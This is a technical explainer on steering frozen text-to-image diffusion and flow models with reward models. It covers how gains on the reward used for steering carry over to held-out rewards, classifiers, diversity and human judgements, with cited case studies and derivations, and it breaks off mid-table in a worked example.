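# Seen and held-out reward in image generators steered at inference time: does the gain generalise?

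## How a reward model steers an image generator

Steering changes how a pretrained image generator samples so that its images score higher with a second network, the reward model. The generator's weights don't change, so it is called frozen. Steering usually raises the score, but the image can still fail to match the prompt. In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) gave Stable Diffusion 1.5, an openly released text-to-image model, the prompt "generate an image of a fly". They steered it with Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), which adjusts the generator's random input by gradient steps that raise the reward. The reward was the LAION Aesthetic Score, a network's estimate of how a person would rate an image from 1 to 10. The resulting image had a high score but contained no fly.

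Over 45 animal prompts, DNO raised the mean Aesthetic Score from 5.37 to 9.04. The score takes only the image as input, not the prompt, as Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*. It therefore could not reflect the missing fly, though anyone who had asked for a fly would have noticed at once. The general question is how far a gain on one reward carries over to measures the procedure did not use, such as other reward models, classifiers, diversity measures and human judgements.

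### From noise to image

A diffusion model is a neural network trained to remove noise from images. To train it, developers add Gaussian noise to real images at many strengths σ and have the network predict the clean image from the noisy one. The noise is a separate random number, drawn from a bell curve, for each value in the image. At the largest σ, almost nothing of the original image remains. To generate an image, the sampler starts from pure noise at that strength and lowers σ in steps, often a few dozen, calling the network at each step. A text-to-image model also takes the prompt as input. Many of these models, including Stable Diffusion, run this process on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder turns into pixels at the end.

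Ma and colleagues write the path from noise to image as an ordinary differential equation:

dx = −σ̇(t) σ(t) ∇ₓ log p(x; σ(t)) dt

Here x is the current noisy image, σ̇ is the rate at which σ changes, and p(x; σ) is the probability density of real images with noise of strength σ added. The gradient points toward images that are more probable at that noise level, and the network supplies it. If D(x, σ) is the prediction of the clean image, then for a perfectly trained network the gradient equals (D(x, σ) − x)/σ². Put that into the equation, and the simplest numerical step from σ down to a smaller σ′ is

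x′ = (σ′/σ) x + (1 − σ′/σ) D(x, σ)

A step that lowers the noise by a tenth keeps nine tenths of the current noisy image and mixes in one tenth of the predicted clean one. The network then makes a new prediction from the result, and the sampler repeats this until no noise is left.

Flow models, which are closely related to diffusion models, learn a velocity instead. At each time t, the network outputs the direction and speed at which the current image should move, and the sampler follows this velocity from noise at t = 0 to a finished image at t = 1. *Spectral Evolution Search* (Ye, Duan and colleagues, 2026) treats both diffusion and flow models as a deterministic map from Gaussian noise to images, so the same prompt and starting noise always give the same image.

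The starting noise is therefore the only source of randomness, unless the sampler also adds a little fresh noise at every step. Samplers that do this compensate with a stronger pull toward probable images, which turns the ordinary differential equation into a stochastic one. Even then, someone who recorded all the noise could reproduce the picture exactly. The noise can therefore be used to control the picture. When Ye and colleagues added perturbations of equal size to the starting noise, the coarse, low-frequency ones rearranged the picture, while the fine-grained ones left it almost unchanged.

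Because the prediction D(x, σ) is itself an image, a reward model can also score it partway through sampling, before the final picture exists. Used this way, the prediction is called the look-ahead. Reward models need it because they are trained on finished pictures and can't reliably score noisy ones. The look-ahead is an average over all the clean pictures that might lie under the noise, and early in sampling there are so many of these that the average is blurry. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) traced the scores of look-aheads over 40 denoising steps, for one landscape prompt and several starting noises. Every run scored low until about step 15. The better runs began to stand out between steps 15 and 30, but the scores generally separated good from bad only after step 30. One prompt is weak evidence for the exact step numbers, but the order of events follows from the averaging.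 Steering early therefore relies on a poor estimate of the reward, while waiting for a better estimate leaves little of the image to change.

### Five reward models

Most rewards in this literature start from CLIP, a model OpenAI published in 2021. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, each of which turns its input into a vector (a list of numbers). Training pulls the vectors of matching image–caption pairs together and pushes those of mismatched pairs apart.

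CLIPScore uses CLIP without further training. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) compute the score as 2.5 · max(cos(c, v), 0), where cos(c, v) is the cosine of the angle between the caption vector c and the image vector v. They multiply by 2.5 because the cosines they observed ranged only from about 0 to 0.4. They designed the score to judge captions written for photographs, but image-generation researchers later used it to judge images generated from captions. It measures how well an image and text match, and it is not trained on human preferences between images.

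The Aesthetic Score comes from LAION, a non-profit that publishes open datasets. *LAION-5B* (2022), the paper on its best-known dataset, used a linear estimator on top of CLIP to pick out attractive images. The later predictor, now in common use, is also a small network of linear layers that takes CLIP's image vector as input. *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* (Taylor, Agnew and colleagues, 2026) reconstructs how LAION's founder, Christoph Schuhmann, built it. About 60% of its training images are photographs that members of an English-language competition website rated between 2002 and 2012. Another 34% are early Stable Diffusion pictures rated by AI enthusiasts, the 50 most active of whom supplied 87.4% of the ratings. The rest are web images, which 18 volunteers rated so that the predictor could judge pictures containing text. Schuhmann chose the architecture and data mix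 by looking at the results and keeping what he liked.

The predictor scores some genres and artists much higher than others. When Taylor and colleagues ran it on 81,444 artworks, mostly Western and modern, cityscapes, landscapes and portraits made up 39% of the collection but 73% of the images scoring 6.5 or more. None of the 4,968 abstract paintings reached 6. Of 214 works by Edouard Cortès, a French painter of street scenes, 208 scored at least 6.5, compared with one of 762 by Picasso. Stability AI pre-trained the earliest versions of Stable Diffusion on images selected by this predictor, so the generator may already be biased towards images the predictor scores highly before any steering begins. LAION had not released a successor to the predictor by January 2026.

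PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward learned from comparisons. A person looks at two pictures made for the same prompt and picks one. Training then adjusts the reward model's scores s₁ and s₂ so that the quantity

exp(s₁) / (exp(s₁) + exp(s₂))

matches the observed choices, as a probability that the person picks the first picture. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, use this form for PickScore, and the loss that Xu and colleagues use for ImageReward comes to the same thing when there are no ties. Only the difference between the scores enters. Training fixes no zero point, and it constrains the scores directly only on the sort of pictures that people were shown.

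Reward models differ in who judged the images and which images they saw. PickScore's judges were users of a free web application (4,375 in the training set) who wrote their own prompts and chose between images from Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants and a related fine-tuned model. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the recorded choices of 631 of these users to fit a separate reward to each person.

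Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) hired 57 contractors for *Human Preference Score v2* (HPSv2), 50 to rank pictures and seven to check the rankings. They objected that the pictures in earlier datasets came almost entirely from Stable Diffusion and its variants, so their training set mixes pictures from four generators with real photographs. They also had ChatGPT rewrite the users' prompts, because many were full of stock style words. For example, 28.5% of the prompts in their source contained "artstation", the name of an art website.

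A professional annotation company supplied ImageReward's annotators, who rated each picture for match to the prompt, fidelity and harmlessness, then ranked the four to nine pictures made for each prompt. ImageReward is the only one of the five not built on CLIP. It uses BLIP, another image-and-text network, which Xu and colleagues found predicted preferences more accurately than CLIP (65.14% against 62.98%).

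| Reward | Base network | What it learned from | Takes the prompt? | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIPScore | CLIP, ViT-B/32 | 400 million image–caption pairs from the web | Yes | Hessel and colleagues |
| Aesthetic Score | CLIP, ViT-L/14 | Ratings of 428,632 images | No | Taylor and colleagues |
| PickScore | CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 583,747 choices and ties | Yes | Kirstain and colleagues |
| HPSv2 | CLIP, ViT-H/14 | 645,090 choices | Yes | Wu and colleagues |
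| ImageReward | BLIP | 136,892 comparisons, less a test set | Yes | Xu and colleagues |

The codes after "CLIP" give the size of the image encoder, from B (small) to H (large); Zhai and colleagues give the sizes for HPSv2 and the Aesthetic Score. So four of the five rewards share CLIP's design and training method, but not the same weights. Rewards with the same name can also differ between papers. Zhai and colleagues compute CLIPScore with the L/14 encoder and report values around 25, while Ma and colleagues report 0.71 for unsteered images.

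Neither these models nor other people predict a person's choices very well. On choices from the web application, PickScore agreed with the user 70.5% of the time, human annotators 68.0%, ImageReward 61.1% and the Aesthetic Score 56.8%, the same as random guessing under a scoring rule that gives half marks for some ties. On ImageReward's test set, ImageReward reached 65.14% and the Aesthetic Score 57.35%. Each team tested on data it had collected itself, which favours its own model.

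### Ways to steer

The simplest method is best-of-n, which generates n finished images, each from a different starting noise, and keeps the one with the highest reward. It requires only the reward model's score for each image.

Resampling generates several images in parallel. At intervals, the sampler predicts how each unfinished image will turn out, scores the predictions, discards the images with low scores and continues from copies of those with high scores.

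Gradient guidance changes the sampling steps themselves. At each step, the sampler calculates how changing the current noisy image would change the look-ahead's reward, then shifts the step in the direction that raises that reward.

Noise optimisation, the method used in the missing-fly example, generates a whole picture, scores it, traces the reward's gradient back through the sampling steps to the noise, adjusts the noise slightly and repeats the process. This takes a lot of time and memory on a large generator. Like guidance, it needs a reward with a usable gradient, unless the procedure estimates one by trial. A reward based on the size of a compressed JPEG file, for example, has no usable gradient.

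Many of these methods are meant, at least in theory, to sample from the tilted distribution, which is the generator's distribution reweighted by the exponential of the scaled reward.

Fine-tuning optimises the same rewards by updating the generator's weights. This training happens once, before use, but a new objective requires more training. Steering adds computation for every image but allows the reward to change from one prompt to the next. On a single A100 graphics processor, Zhai and colleagues list 2 to 24 hours of training for three fine-tuning methods, compared with five minutes per image for DNO and 0.04 minutes for an unsteered image.

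Inference-time steering and fine-tuning also differ in how far they can move the output. Ma and colleagues argue that search leaves the learned model untouched, so the selected samples stay within what the generator learned to produce, while heavy fine-tuning can collapse the generator onto a single high-scoring look. Samples do stay within that range in best-of-n, where every candidate is an ordinary sample, but noise optimisation can arrive at noise that the generator would almost never have drawn. The two approaches can also be combined. Fine-tuning had raised the PickScore of one version of Stable Diffusion XL from 22.39 to 22.54, and Ma and colleagues raised it to 23.54 by searching with a group of rewards that included PickScore.

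### Seen reward, held-out reward and transfer

The seen reward is the one whose score or gradient the steering procedure uses. A held-out reward is used only to evaluate the result. The same reward model can be seen in one experiment and held out in another. Ma and colleagues, for example, searched with the Aesthetic Score, CLIPScore and ImageReward in turn, so each was seen in one run and held out in the others. The broader term "held-out measure" also includes classifiers, diversity measures and human judgements.

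Steering strength is how strongly the procedure optimises the seen reward. For best-of-n it is the number of candidates, for gradient guidance the scale of the added reward gradient, and for noise optimisation the number of gradient steps. Researchers count the work in different units. Ma and colleagues count calls to the generator's network, and one of their searches with the generator FLUX.1-dev used 3,840 calls at 30 per image, or 128 candidates. Ye and colleagues count reward evaluations, one per candidate. Neither unit makes different methods directly comparable. In tests by Zhai and colleagues, the best of 50 images reached a mean Aesthetic Score of 6.11, while 50 steps of DNO reached 9.04.

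Rewards come on unrelated scales, so a comparison of gains needs a common unit. Transfer uses the spread of each score over unsteered images:

transfer = (held-out gain ÷ held-out standard deviation) / (seen gain ÷ seen standard deviation)

In an invented example, unsteered images have a mean Aesthetic Score of 5.5 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a mean ImageReward of 0.2 with a standard deviation of 1.0. Steering by the Aesthetic Score raises the means to 6.5 and 0.7. The seen gain is (6.5 − 5.5)/0.5 = 2 standard deviations, the held-out gain is (0.7 − 0.2)/1.0 = 0.5 standard deviations, and transfer is 0.5/2 = 0.25. If the gains were compared in raw points, 1.0 against 0.5, half the gain would seem to have carried over.

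A transfer of 1 means the held-out reward rose as much as the seen reward, 0 means it did not change, and a negative value means it fell. Transfer is measured at a single steering strength, so it can be positive even when there is over-optimisation. Over-optimisation, which many papers call reward hacking, occurs when further steering raises the seen reward while held-out measures fall. If stronger steering in the invented case raised the Aesthetic Score further to 7.5 and lowered ImageReward back to 0.5, transfer would still be positive, although the extra steering had made the held-out score worse.

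## What makes a score held out, and what held-out scores miss

It is easy to check that a steering procedure never uses a given reward, but that reward may still share errors with the one used for steering. HPSv2 and PickScore, for example, are both CLIP networks with the same encoder size, and both were trained on people's choices between generated pictures. If both overrated saturated colours, steering by HPSv2 toward saturated colours would raise both scores, and the shared error would look like a real improvement. A held-out reward can only reveal errors that it doesn't share with the seen reward, so being held out is a matter of degree.

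### Degrees of independence

The table lists possible judges for images steered by HPSv2, starting with the one most likely to share its errors.

| Judge | Example | What it has in common with HPSv2 | Takes the prompt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward on the same base network | PickScore | CLIP with the same encoder size; people's choices between generated images | Yes |
| Reward on another base network | ImageReward | People's rankings of generated images; prompts from the same collection | Yes |
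| Classifier or object detector | An ImageNet classifier | Sometimes the pretraining, but no preference data | No, it checks for given classes |
| Image features | DINOv2 | Pretraining on a large image collection | No |
| People | Paid annotators | HPSv2 learned to predict their choices | Yes |

ImageReward uses BLIP instead of CLIP, which removes one source of shared error but leaves others. In *Bias at the End of the Score*, Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026) point out that ImageReward and HPSv2 both took their prompts from DiffusionDB, a collection written by anonymous users. Both models could have picked up a fashion in those prompts or a taste common among annotators.

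A classifier trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, is not trained on human preferences. It gives each class a probability, so it can test whether a picture meant to show a lion does show one. An object detector can also locate and count objects. GenEval, a benchmark for text-to-image models, uses a detector to check whether the objects in a picture, and their number, colour and position, match the prompt. These tests check only what a picture shows, so an ugly picture can pass them.

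DINOv2 learned from images without captions or class labels. It turns each image into a vector, and images that look alike get similar vectors. To get a score, researchers have to compare an image's vector with those of other images. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026), a study of steering by the Aesthetic Score, does this in two ways. Its diversity measure is one minus the average cosine similarity between the vectors of 64 images of the same class. Its precision measure is the share of generated images that lie within a set distance of a real image, where that distance is how far the real image is from its fifth-nearest real neighbour. Real photographs left out of the reference set score only 0.87 on precision, so a generator that scores 0.87 already does as well as real photographs.

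People come last in the table because the reward models are meant to stand in for them. Human judgments are still a noisy standard because people often disagree with one another.

Researchers have to decide how closely a metric can be related to the training objective and still count as held out. In *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models*, Passaro, Lee and colleagues (2026) exclude any metric that uses the same encoder as the training objective, or a closely related one. They therefore disregard DINOv2 results for a model trained with features from DINO, DINOv2's predecessor. They do accept a small OpenCLIP network as a judge of a model trained with features from a larger CLIP network, because the small one was trained on different data and then trained further on visual similarity. A stricter reader could exclude every encoder built like CLIP.

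A judge can also be useful if it shares a network with the seen reward but takes different inputs. The Aesthetic Score and CLIPScore both rely on CLIP, but only CLIPScore uses the prompt, so it can detect when a subject named in the prompt is missing from the image. Zhai and colleagues used CLIPScore to check their own method and found that a weaker constraint on the optimisation raised the seen reward but lowered CLIPScore.

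### CLIP guidance in GLIDE

*GLIDE* (Nichol, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2021) provides an early case of a related judge and an unrelated one disagreeing. The paper introduced a 3.5-billion-parameter text-to-image diffusion model, built at OpenAI, and compared two ways of making its images follow the caption more closely.

CLIP guidance is a form of gradient guidance in which the seen reward is CLIP's measure of how well image and caption match. At each denoising step, the generator predicts a mean μ and a variance Σ for the next, slightly cleaner image. The sampler then moves the mean:

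μ̂ = μ + s Σ ∇ₓ (f(x) · g(c))

Here f(x) is CLIP's vector for the current noisy image x, g(c) is its vector for the caption c, and s is the guidance scale. Ordinary CLIP networks are not trained on noisy images, so Nichol and colleagues trained a CLIP network on them.

Classifier-free guidance needs no second network. The generator predicts the noise ε in the image twice, once with the caption and once with an empty caption ∅, and the sampler exaggerates the difference:

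ε̂ = ε(x, ∅) + s (ε(x, c) − ε(x, ∅))

At s = 1 this is ordinary sampling. At s = 3 the caption's influence on the prediction is three times as large.

Nichol and colleagues first compared classifier-free guidance with CLIP guidance using automatic metrics, on captions from MS-COCO, a standard set of captioned photographs. They raised each method's guidance scale and plotted three pairs of metrics against each other. Classifier-free guidance gave the best or nearly the best trade-off on two of the plots, including the plot of precision against recall (the share of the variety in real images that the generated ones cover). On the third plot, CLIP guidance did better, raising the CLIP score far more than classifier-free guidance did.

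This CLIP score came from ViT-B/16, which OpenAI had already released, while a different CLIP network guided the sampling. The guiding network was larger and trained on noisy 64 × 64 images, and half of its training data came from the dataset used for the released CLIP. The score was held out by the usual definition. Nichol and colleagues nevertheless suspected that CLIP guidance was producing adversarial examples for the scoring network, meaning images that score highly without matching the caption better.

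They then asked people. Each evaluator saw two 256 × 256 images and chose the one that looked more photorealistic or the one that better matched the caption. A tie counted as half a win for each method. There were 1,000 comparisons for each question, and the wins were converted to Elo scores, the rating system used in chess:

| Method | Photorealism | Caption match |
|---|---|---|
| No guidance | −88.6 | −106.2 |
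| CLIP guidance, scale 2 | −73.2 | 29.3 |
| Classifier-free guidance, scale 3 | 82.7 | 110.9 |

A difference of d Elo points corresponds to an expected win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). People preferred classifier-free guidance to CLIP guidance, with an expected win rate of about 71% on photorealism and still 62% on caption match, which the CLIP score is supposed to measure.

CLIP guidance's gain in caption match did carry over to human judges, but realism barely changed. The Elo scores imply that CLIP guidance beats unguided images about 69% of the time on caption match and 52% on photorealism. Nichol and colleagues had chosen each method's guidance scale using an earlier round of human comparisons, so the table compares both methods at their best. It doesn't show how CLIP guidance performs when its guidance scale is set too high.

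The human results show that the CLIP score ranked the two methods wrongly, but they don't prove that adversarial examples were the reason. CLIP guidance might instead have strengthened a visible feature that CLIP associates with captions but that people care little about. The automatic plots also came from 64 × 64 images, while people judged larger ones.

Any judge used to choose the guidance scale is also no longer held out. GLIDE used people to choose it. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (2022), which introduced OpenAI's next generator, unCLIP, instead used a small CLIP-based predictor of human photorealism judgements to tune every model's sampling settings before the human comparisons. The predictor was therefore a seen score, even though the sampler never used its gradient, and people remained held out.

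The same thing happens in recent work on steering. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026) tries four guidance strengths for each method and reports all its metrics at the strength whose images come closest to the target distribution, as measured by a distance between image vectors. This is a reasonable way to compare methods at their best, but the distance is no longer fully held out, so the metrics that played no part in the choice deserve more weight. The paper also holds out some of its training labels. Testing a fitted reward on these labels shows whether it has merely memorised its examples, but cannot reveal an error in the labelling itself.

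### Fifty ImageNet pairs

*When Inference-Time Reward Steering Hacks the Reward*, a 2026 case study from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses several held-out judges and a task whose right answer is easy to check. Its generator takes an ImageNet class, such as "panda", and no text. The prompt names another class, such as "lion", and influences the picture only through the reward, so steering has to turn a panda into a lion. A classifier can then estimate the probability that the picture shows a lion.

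The sampler comes from *Meta Flow Maps enable scalable reward alignment* (2026). A flow map is a network that covers many small sampling steps in one jump. This one takes a partly noisy image and some fresh noise, and returns one clean image that could lie underneath. Changing the fresh noise changes the clean image. The reward can therefore score several sharp candidates rather than the blurry average of them that an ordinary look-ahead would produce.

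The case study covers 50 pairs of classes, chosen to span a range of distances between the two names, measured by CLIP's text encoder. Steering works when the names are close. For example, for the change from panda to lion, a held-out classifier gives "lion" a probability of 0.81.

Beyond a certain distance, the seen reward stays high but the other measures get worse. The steered images still score 0.34 on HPSv2, close to the score when prompt and class match. But two held-out classifiers give the class named in the prompt a probability of only about 0.14, and ImageReward averages −0.71, compared with +0.30 for matched images. In DINOv2's feature space, the images lie far from both the class the generator started with and the class named in the prompt.

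By the DINOv2 measure, the pictures left the starting class without reaching the target class, yet HPSv2 scored them as if they had reached it. Steering that was only too weak would have kept them near the starting class. The classifier probability is an average, so 0.14 could mean that one picture in seven clearly shows the right animal and the rest don't show it at all.

ImageReward is the least independent of these judges, but it still gave the failed images low scores, so in this case a second reward built on a different base network was enough to detect the problem. The pattern also appeared when PickScore was the steering reward, which makes a quirk of HPSv2 a less likely explanation. But PickScore is also built on CLIP, so the cause could still be a weakness common to CLIP-based rewards.

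The case study also tests a partial remedy, steering by r + λπ, where r is the original reward, π is a classifier term that favours valid members of a class, and λ sets the weight of π. Raising λ preserves the class better but lowers the steering reward, and both change smoothly. The case study calls this a trade-off and does not claim to have fixed the problem. Once a classifier is part of the objective, its probability is a seen score, so another measure is needed to check whether the image is right.

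The authors add that all four of their checks come from the same "CLIP-style pretraining ecosystem", and they treat the checks as proxies for the truth. When these related networks all reject an image, their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among four unrelated networks would be. The description fits DINOv2 less well, because it was not trained to match images with captions. None of the four checks is a human rater, and all the results come from one generative set-up.

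The test is also harsher than ordinary use. A text-to-image model receives the prompt directly, so the reward usually has to improve a picture that already shows roughly the right thing. The failures appear when the subject comes from the reward alone and is far from what the generator would otherwise draw.

### Diversity

Every reward described so far scores one image at a time. To compare steered and unsteered images, researchers average the scores:

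mean score = (r(x₁) + … + r(xₙ)) / n

Suppose one generator produces 64 different zebras whose scores average 1.0, and another produces the same zebra 64 times, with a score of 1.0 each time. The mean is identical. This is true of any score r that looks at single images, however independent it is of the seen reward, and it is equally true of a person who rates pictures one by one. A more independent judge therefore does not help. The measure has to compare images with each other, for example by averaging over all pairs:

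diversity = average of 1 − cos(zᵢ, zⱼ)

Here zᵢ is a feature vector for image i. The 64 identical zebras have a diversity of 0.

Passaro and colleagues measured this loss in fine-tuned generators rather than steered ones, but their results show how large it can be. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with GenEval as the seen reward, then generated 64 images for each of 256 prompts. They measured diversity with DreamSim, a measure of visual similarity trained to agree with human judgements.

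One existing fine-tuning method, RAM, raised the GenEval score from 0.63 to 0.96. But diversity fell by 42% (from 0.302 to 0.174) on GenEval prompts, the kind the reward covered, and by 22% (from 0.274 to 0.213) on DrawBench prompts, which the training did not use.

Passaro and colleagues also computed ImageReward and PickScore, which were held out because the training used only GenEval. They left both out of their measures of reward hacking because neither can detect a model that produces nearly the same image from every starting noise. The seen reward was a detector-based test and the held-out rewards were preference models, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement, but the held-out rewards still could not detect the loss of variety.

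A penalty that keeps the fine-tuned model close to the original preserved some diversity. At a GenEval score of 0.95, raising RAM's penalty weight from 1 to 3 increased diversity from 0.163 to 0.184. At a weight of 4, the model no longer reached 0.95. Passaro and colleagues preserved more diversity by adding a reward for being unlike the other images made for the same prompt. This raised diversity to 0.225 at a GenEval score of 0.96, still well below the original model's 0.302. The added reward used one of DreamSim's networks and the evaluation used another, so that the evaluation would not simply repeat the training objective.

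There is a theoretical reason to expect a similar loss from steering. The ideal result of fine-tuning with such a penalty is

p*(x) ∝ p(x) exp(r(x)/β)

where p is the original generator's distribution and β is the weight of the penalty. This is the tilted distribution that many steering methods also aim for. A sampler that reached it exactly would concentrate on high-scoring images too, as strongly as β and the reward required. Real fine-tuning and real steering only approximate this target, and they do so in different ways, so the figures above should not be read as predictions for steering.

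Diversity is harder to measure for steering because it takes more compute. A steering method usually returns one image per request, so measuring its diversity requires repeating the whole procedure for the same prompt. If each result is the best of 128 candidates, a set of 64 results requires 8,192 generated images for a single prompt. *Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* reports 64 outputs per class for most methods, but for one comparison method, which took 32 GPU-seconds per output, it uses an earlier run with eight outputs per class.

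People can also judge diversity if asked. In the comparison of unCLIP with GLIDE, evaluators answered separate questions about photorealism, caption match and diversity. At the high guidance scales that GLIDE needs for photorealistic images, they found unCLIP's images more diverse but comparable in photorealism and caption match, so questions about quality alone would have missed the difference.

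### Race and gender

Abdel Magid and colleagues looked for a change that need not lower scores for quality or prompt match. Pictures of a White doctor and a Black doctor fit the prompt "photo of a doctor working in a hospital" equally well, so nothing in the prompt would justify a lower score from a reward model if steering turned one into the other.

The experiments used ReNO, a noise-optimisation method for generators that produce an image in one step, with 100 gradient steps on each starting noise. The three generators were SD-Turbo, SDXL-Turbo and a one-step version of PixArt-α. The seen reward was PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, CLIP or the Aesthetic Score. As a control, the experiments also optimised a reward that involves no training data and is based only on the amount of fine detail in the image.

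Each run had to start from an image of a person whose apparent race and gender were known, although the prompt named neither. For 15 occupations, four racial groups and two genders, the researchers made reference pictures with explicit prompts such as "photo of a Black female doctor", then adjusted the starting noise until the neutral prompt produced a similar person. This often failed for some groups, so the numbers of starting images were uneven: 1,114 White, 461 Black, 147 Asian and 78 Latino.

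The classifier labelled the people in the images before and after steering by comparing CLIP's vector for each image with average vectors for photographs of real people who had reported their own race and gender. The table gives the share of images in each group that the classifier labelled White after steering. The last column is the plain average of the three groups.

| Seen reward | Asian to White | Black to White | Latino to White | Average |
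|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPSv2 | 93.2% | 86.1% | 88.5% | 89% |
| ImageReward | 83.7% | 80.5% | 64.1% | 76% |
| CLIP | 40.1% | 32.8% | 35.9% | 36% |
| PickScore | 30.6% | 8.0% | 24.4% | 21% |
| Aesthetic Score | 15.6% | 5.7% | 38.5% | 20% |
| Control (fine detail) | 15.0% | 10.4% | 33.3% | 20% |

In the table's control, where the reward had nothing to do with people, about a fifth of the images still changed label, whether because the optimisation disturbed the picture or because the classifier made mistakes. Optimising for PickScore or the Aesthetic Score changed no more labels than this on average. HPSv2 and ImageReward changed far more, and CLIP changed fewer than those two but still more than the control.

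Images of White people mostly stayed White under HPSv2 (99.1%) and ImageReward (96.7%), so the change went in one direction. When the researchers minimised the reward instead, the average share of non-White images that became White fell from 89% to about 25% for HPSv2, and from 76% to about 30% for ImageReward. The direction of the change therefore depends on the reward, and disturbance from the optimisation cannot explain most of the change.

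Steering also changed apparent gender. The classifier labelled 38.6% of the images of women as male after steering with ImageReward, and 25.8% after steering with CLIP. Changes from male to female were rarer, at 9.6% and 13.4% respectively.

In a separate experiment, the prompts did name the person's gender, and sometimes their race, as in "full body photo of a Black male riding a bike". Steering with PickScore raised the share of images that a sexual-content classifier flagged by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. A different network measured how much of the visible person was bare skin, and that share rose 2.3 times as much for women as for men. PickScore had hardly shifted race more than the control did, so a reward that looks harmless on one held-out measure can do badly on another.

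The race and gender classifier is not fully independent of the rewards, because it uses the same CLIP encoder as the Aesthetic Score. It also measures resemblance to a set of portraits, which roughly approximates how a person would see the picture. The shared encoder is less of a concern for the largest effects, which came from ImageReward and HPSv2. ImageReward is built on BLIP and HPSv2 uses a different CLIP encoder, so steering towards them did not directly optimise the classifier's features. The study used only one-step generators and one optimiser, and it doesn't show how often best-of-n would have the same effect.

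To find the cause, Abdel Magid and colleagues scored existing sets of matched images in which the people differ mainly in race or gender. HPSv2 and ImageReward ranked images of White people highest on average and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as a photo of a "dishonest" person. For occupations, the score gap between women and men tended to follow the share of women in that job in US labour statistics.

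HPSv2 and ImageReward have different base networks, and in the ImageNet study ImageReward gave low scores to the images on which HPSv2 had failed. But here the two rewards share a preference, so changing a Black doctor to a White one would tend to raise both scores. If someone steered by HPSv2 and used ImageReward as the held-out reward, the evaluation would count that change as part of the gain.

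## Why the seen reward can rise while the held-out reward falls

Steering raises the seen reward r, but a held-out reward h may rise or fall, depending on how it varies with r among the images that steering favours. A short calculation gives the exact condition for h to rise under an idealised form of steering.

### The tilted distribution

Let p(x) be the probability that the frozen generator produces image x for some prompt. With a steering strength λ in place of 1/β, the tilted distribution is

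p_λ(x) = p(x) exp(λ r(x)) / Z(λ)

Z(λ) is the average of exp(λ r) over unsteered images, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. At λ = 0 the probabilities don't change. At λ = 1, if one image scores a point higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by e (about 2.7).

This distribution is the best compromise between a high reward and staying close to the generator. The KL divergence measures how far a distribution q has moved from p:

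KL(q‖p) = E_q[log q(x) − log p(x)]

E_q means the average over images drawn from q. The divergence is 0 if q and p are the same and positive otherwise. For any q, inserting the formula for p_λ gives

KL(q‖p_λ) = KL(q‖p) − λ E_q[r] + log Z(λ)

and rearranging gives

E_q[r] − KL(q‖p)/λ = (log Z(λ) − KL(q‖p_λ)) / λ

On the right, only KL(q‖p_λ) depends on q, so the right side is largest when that term is 0, which happens when q is the tilted distribution p_λ. So p_λ maximises the average seen reward minus KL/λ, an objective that does not include the held-out reward. No other distribution with the same KL divergence has a higher average seen reward.

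The derivation holds whether x is an image or a text. *Are we really tilting?* (Dandapanthula and Boffi, 2026) gives the same formula as the target of reward guidance in flow and diffusion models. Practical samplers often miss that target, but the calculations below assume they reach it.

### A covariance decides the direction

What does slightly stronger steering do to h? As λ increases, the probability of each image changes at the rate p_λ(x)(r(x) − E_λ[r]), where E_λ is the average over tilted images. Images with above-average r become more likely and the rest become less likely. Multiplying by h(x) and adding up over all images gives

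d/dλ E_λ[h] = E_λ[h (r − E_λ[r])] = Cov_λ(h, r)

The held-out reward h rises exactly as long as its covariance with the seen reward r is positive among the steered images, meaning that images with a higher r also tend to have a higher h. The seen reward never falls, because the covariance of r with itself is its variance, which is never negative.

At λ = 0 the covariance is that of unsteered images. For very weak steering, transfer equals the correlation between h and r across these images, because transfer measures both gains in standard deviations. A researcher can estimate this correlation with little compute by scoring a batch of unsteered images with both rewards. At higher λ the covariance is that of steered images, which are a different population, and its sign can change.

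### Gaussian scores

Suppose that h and r follow a joint Gaussian distribution over unsteered images, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that their correlation is 0.5. Then

h = 0.5 r + 0.87 ε

where ε is Gaussian noise independent of r. Tilting moves the mean of r to λ and leaves its spread alone, so the covariance stays at 0.5 however strong the steering. Every point gained on r brings half a point on h.

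Best-of-n has the same effect, because it selects on r alone and ε still averages 0 among the winners. The gain in r is the expected maximum of n standard Gaussian draws:

| n | Gain in r | Gain in h | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.77 | 0.88 | 1.84 |
| 200 | 2.75 | 1.37 | 4.30 |

Transfer is 0.5 in every row. The seen reward overstates the improvement because selection favours images whose scores happen to be too high. The held-out reward h still rises whenever candidates are added, though by less and less. Going from 16 to 200 candidates adds only 0.49 to h.

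The KL column follows from the percentile of the winner. Rank unsteered images by r and let u, between 0 and 1, be the fraction that score lower than the winner. All n candidates fall below a given u with probability uⁿ, so the winner's percentile has density n uⁿ⁻¹, compared with a density of 1 for an ordinary image. The KL divergence is the average of log n + (n − 1) log u. Since log u averages −1/n,

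KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

with natural logarithms. If there are no ties, the result depends only on n and is the same for every reward and generator. The density also never exceeds n, so best-of-n can make no kind of image more than n times as likely as before.

For Gaussian scores, the tilted distribution has a KL divergence of λ²/2, so it gains √(2 KL) on the seen reward. At a divergence of 4.30, the gain is 2.93, slightly more than the 2.75 from taking the best of 200 samples.

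### A rare exploit

Now suppose that the generator produces three kinds of image. The third is an exploit, meaning an image that the seen reward badly overrates:

| Kind | Share of unsteered images | r | h |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.900 | 0 | 0 |
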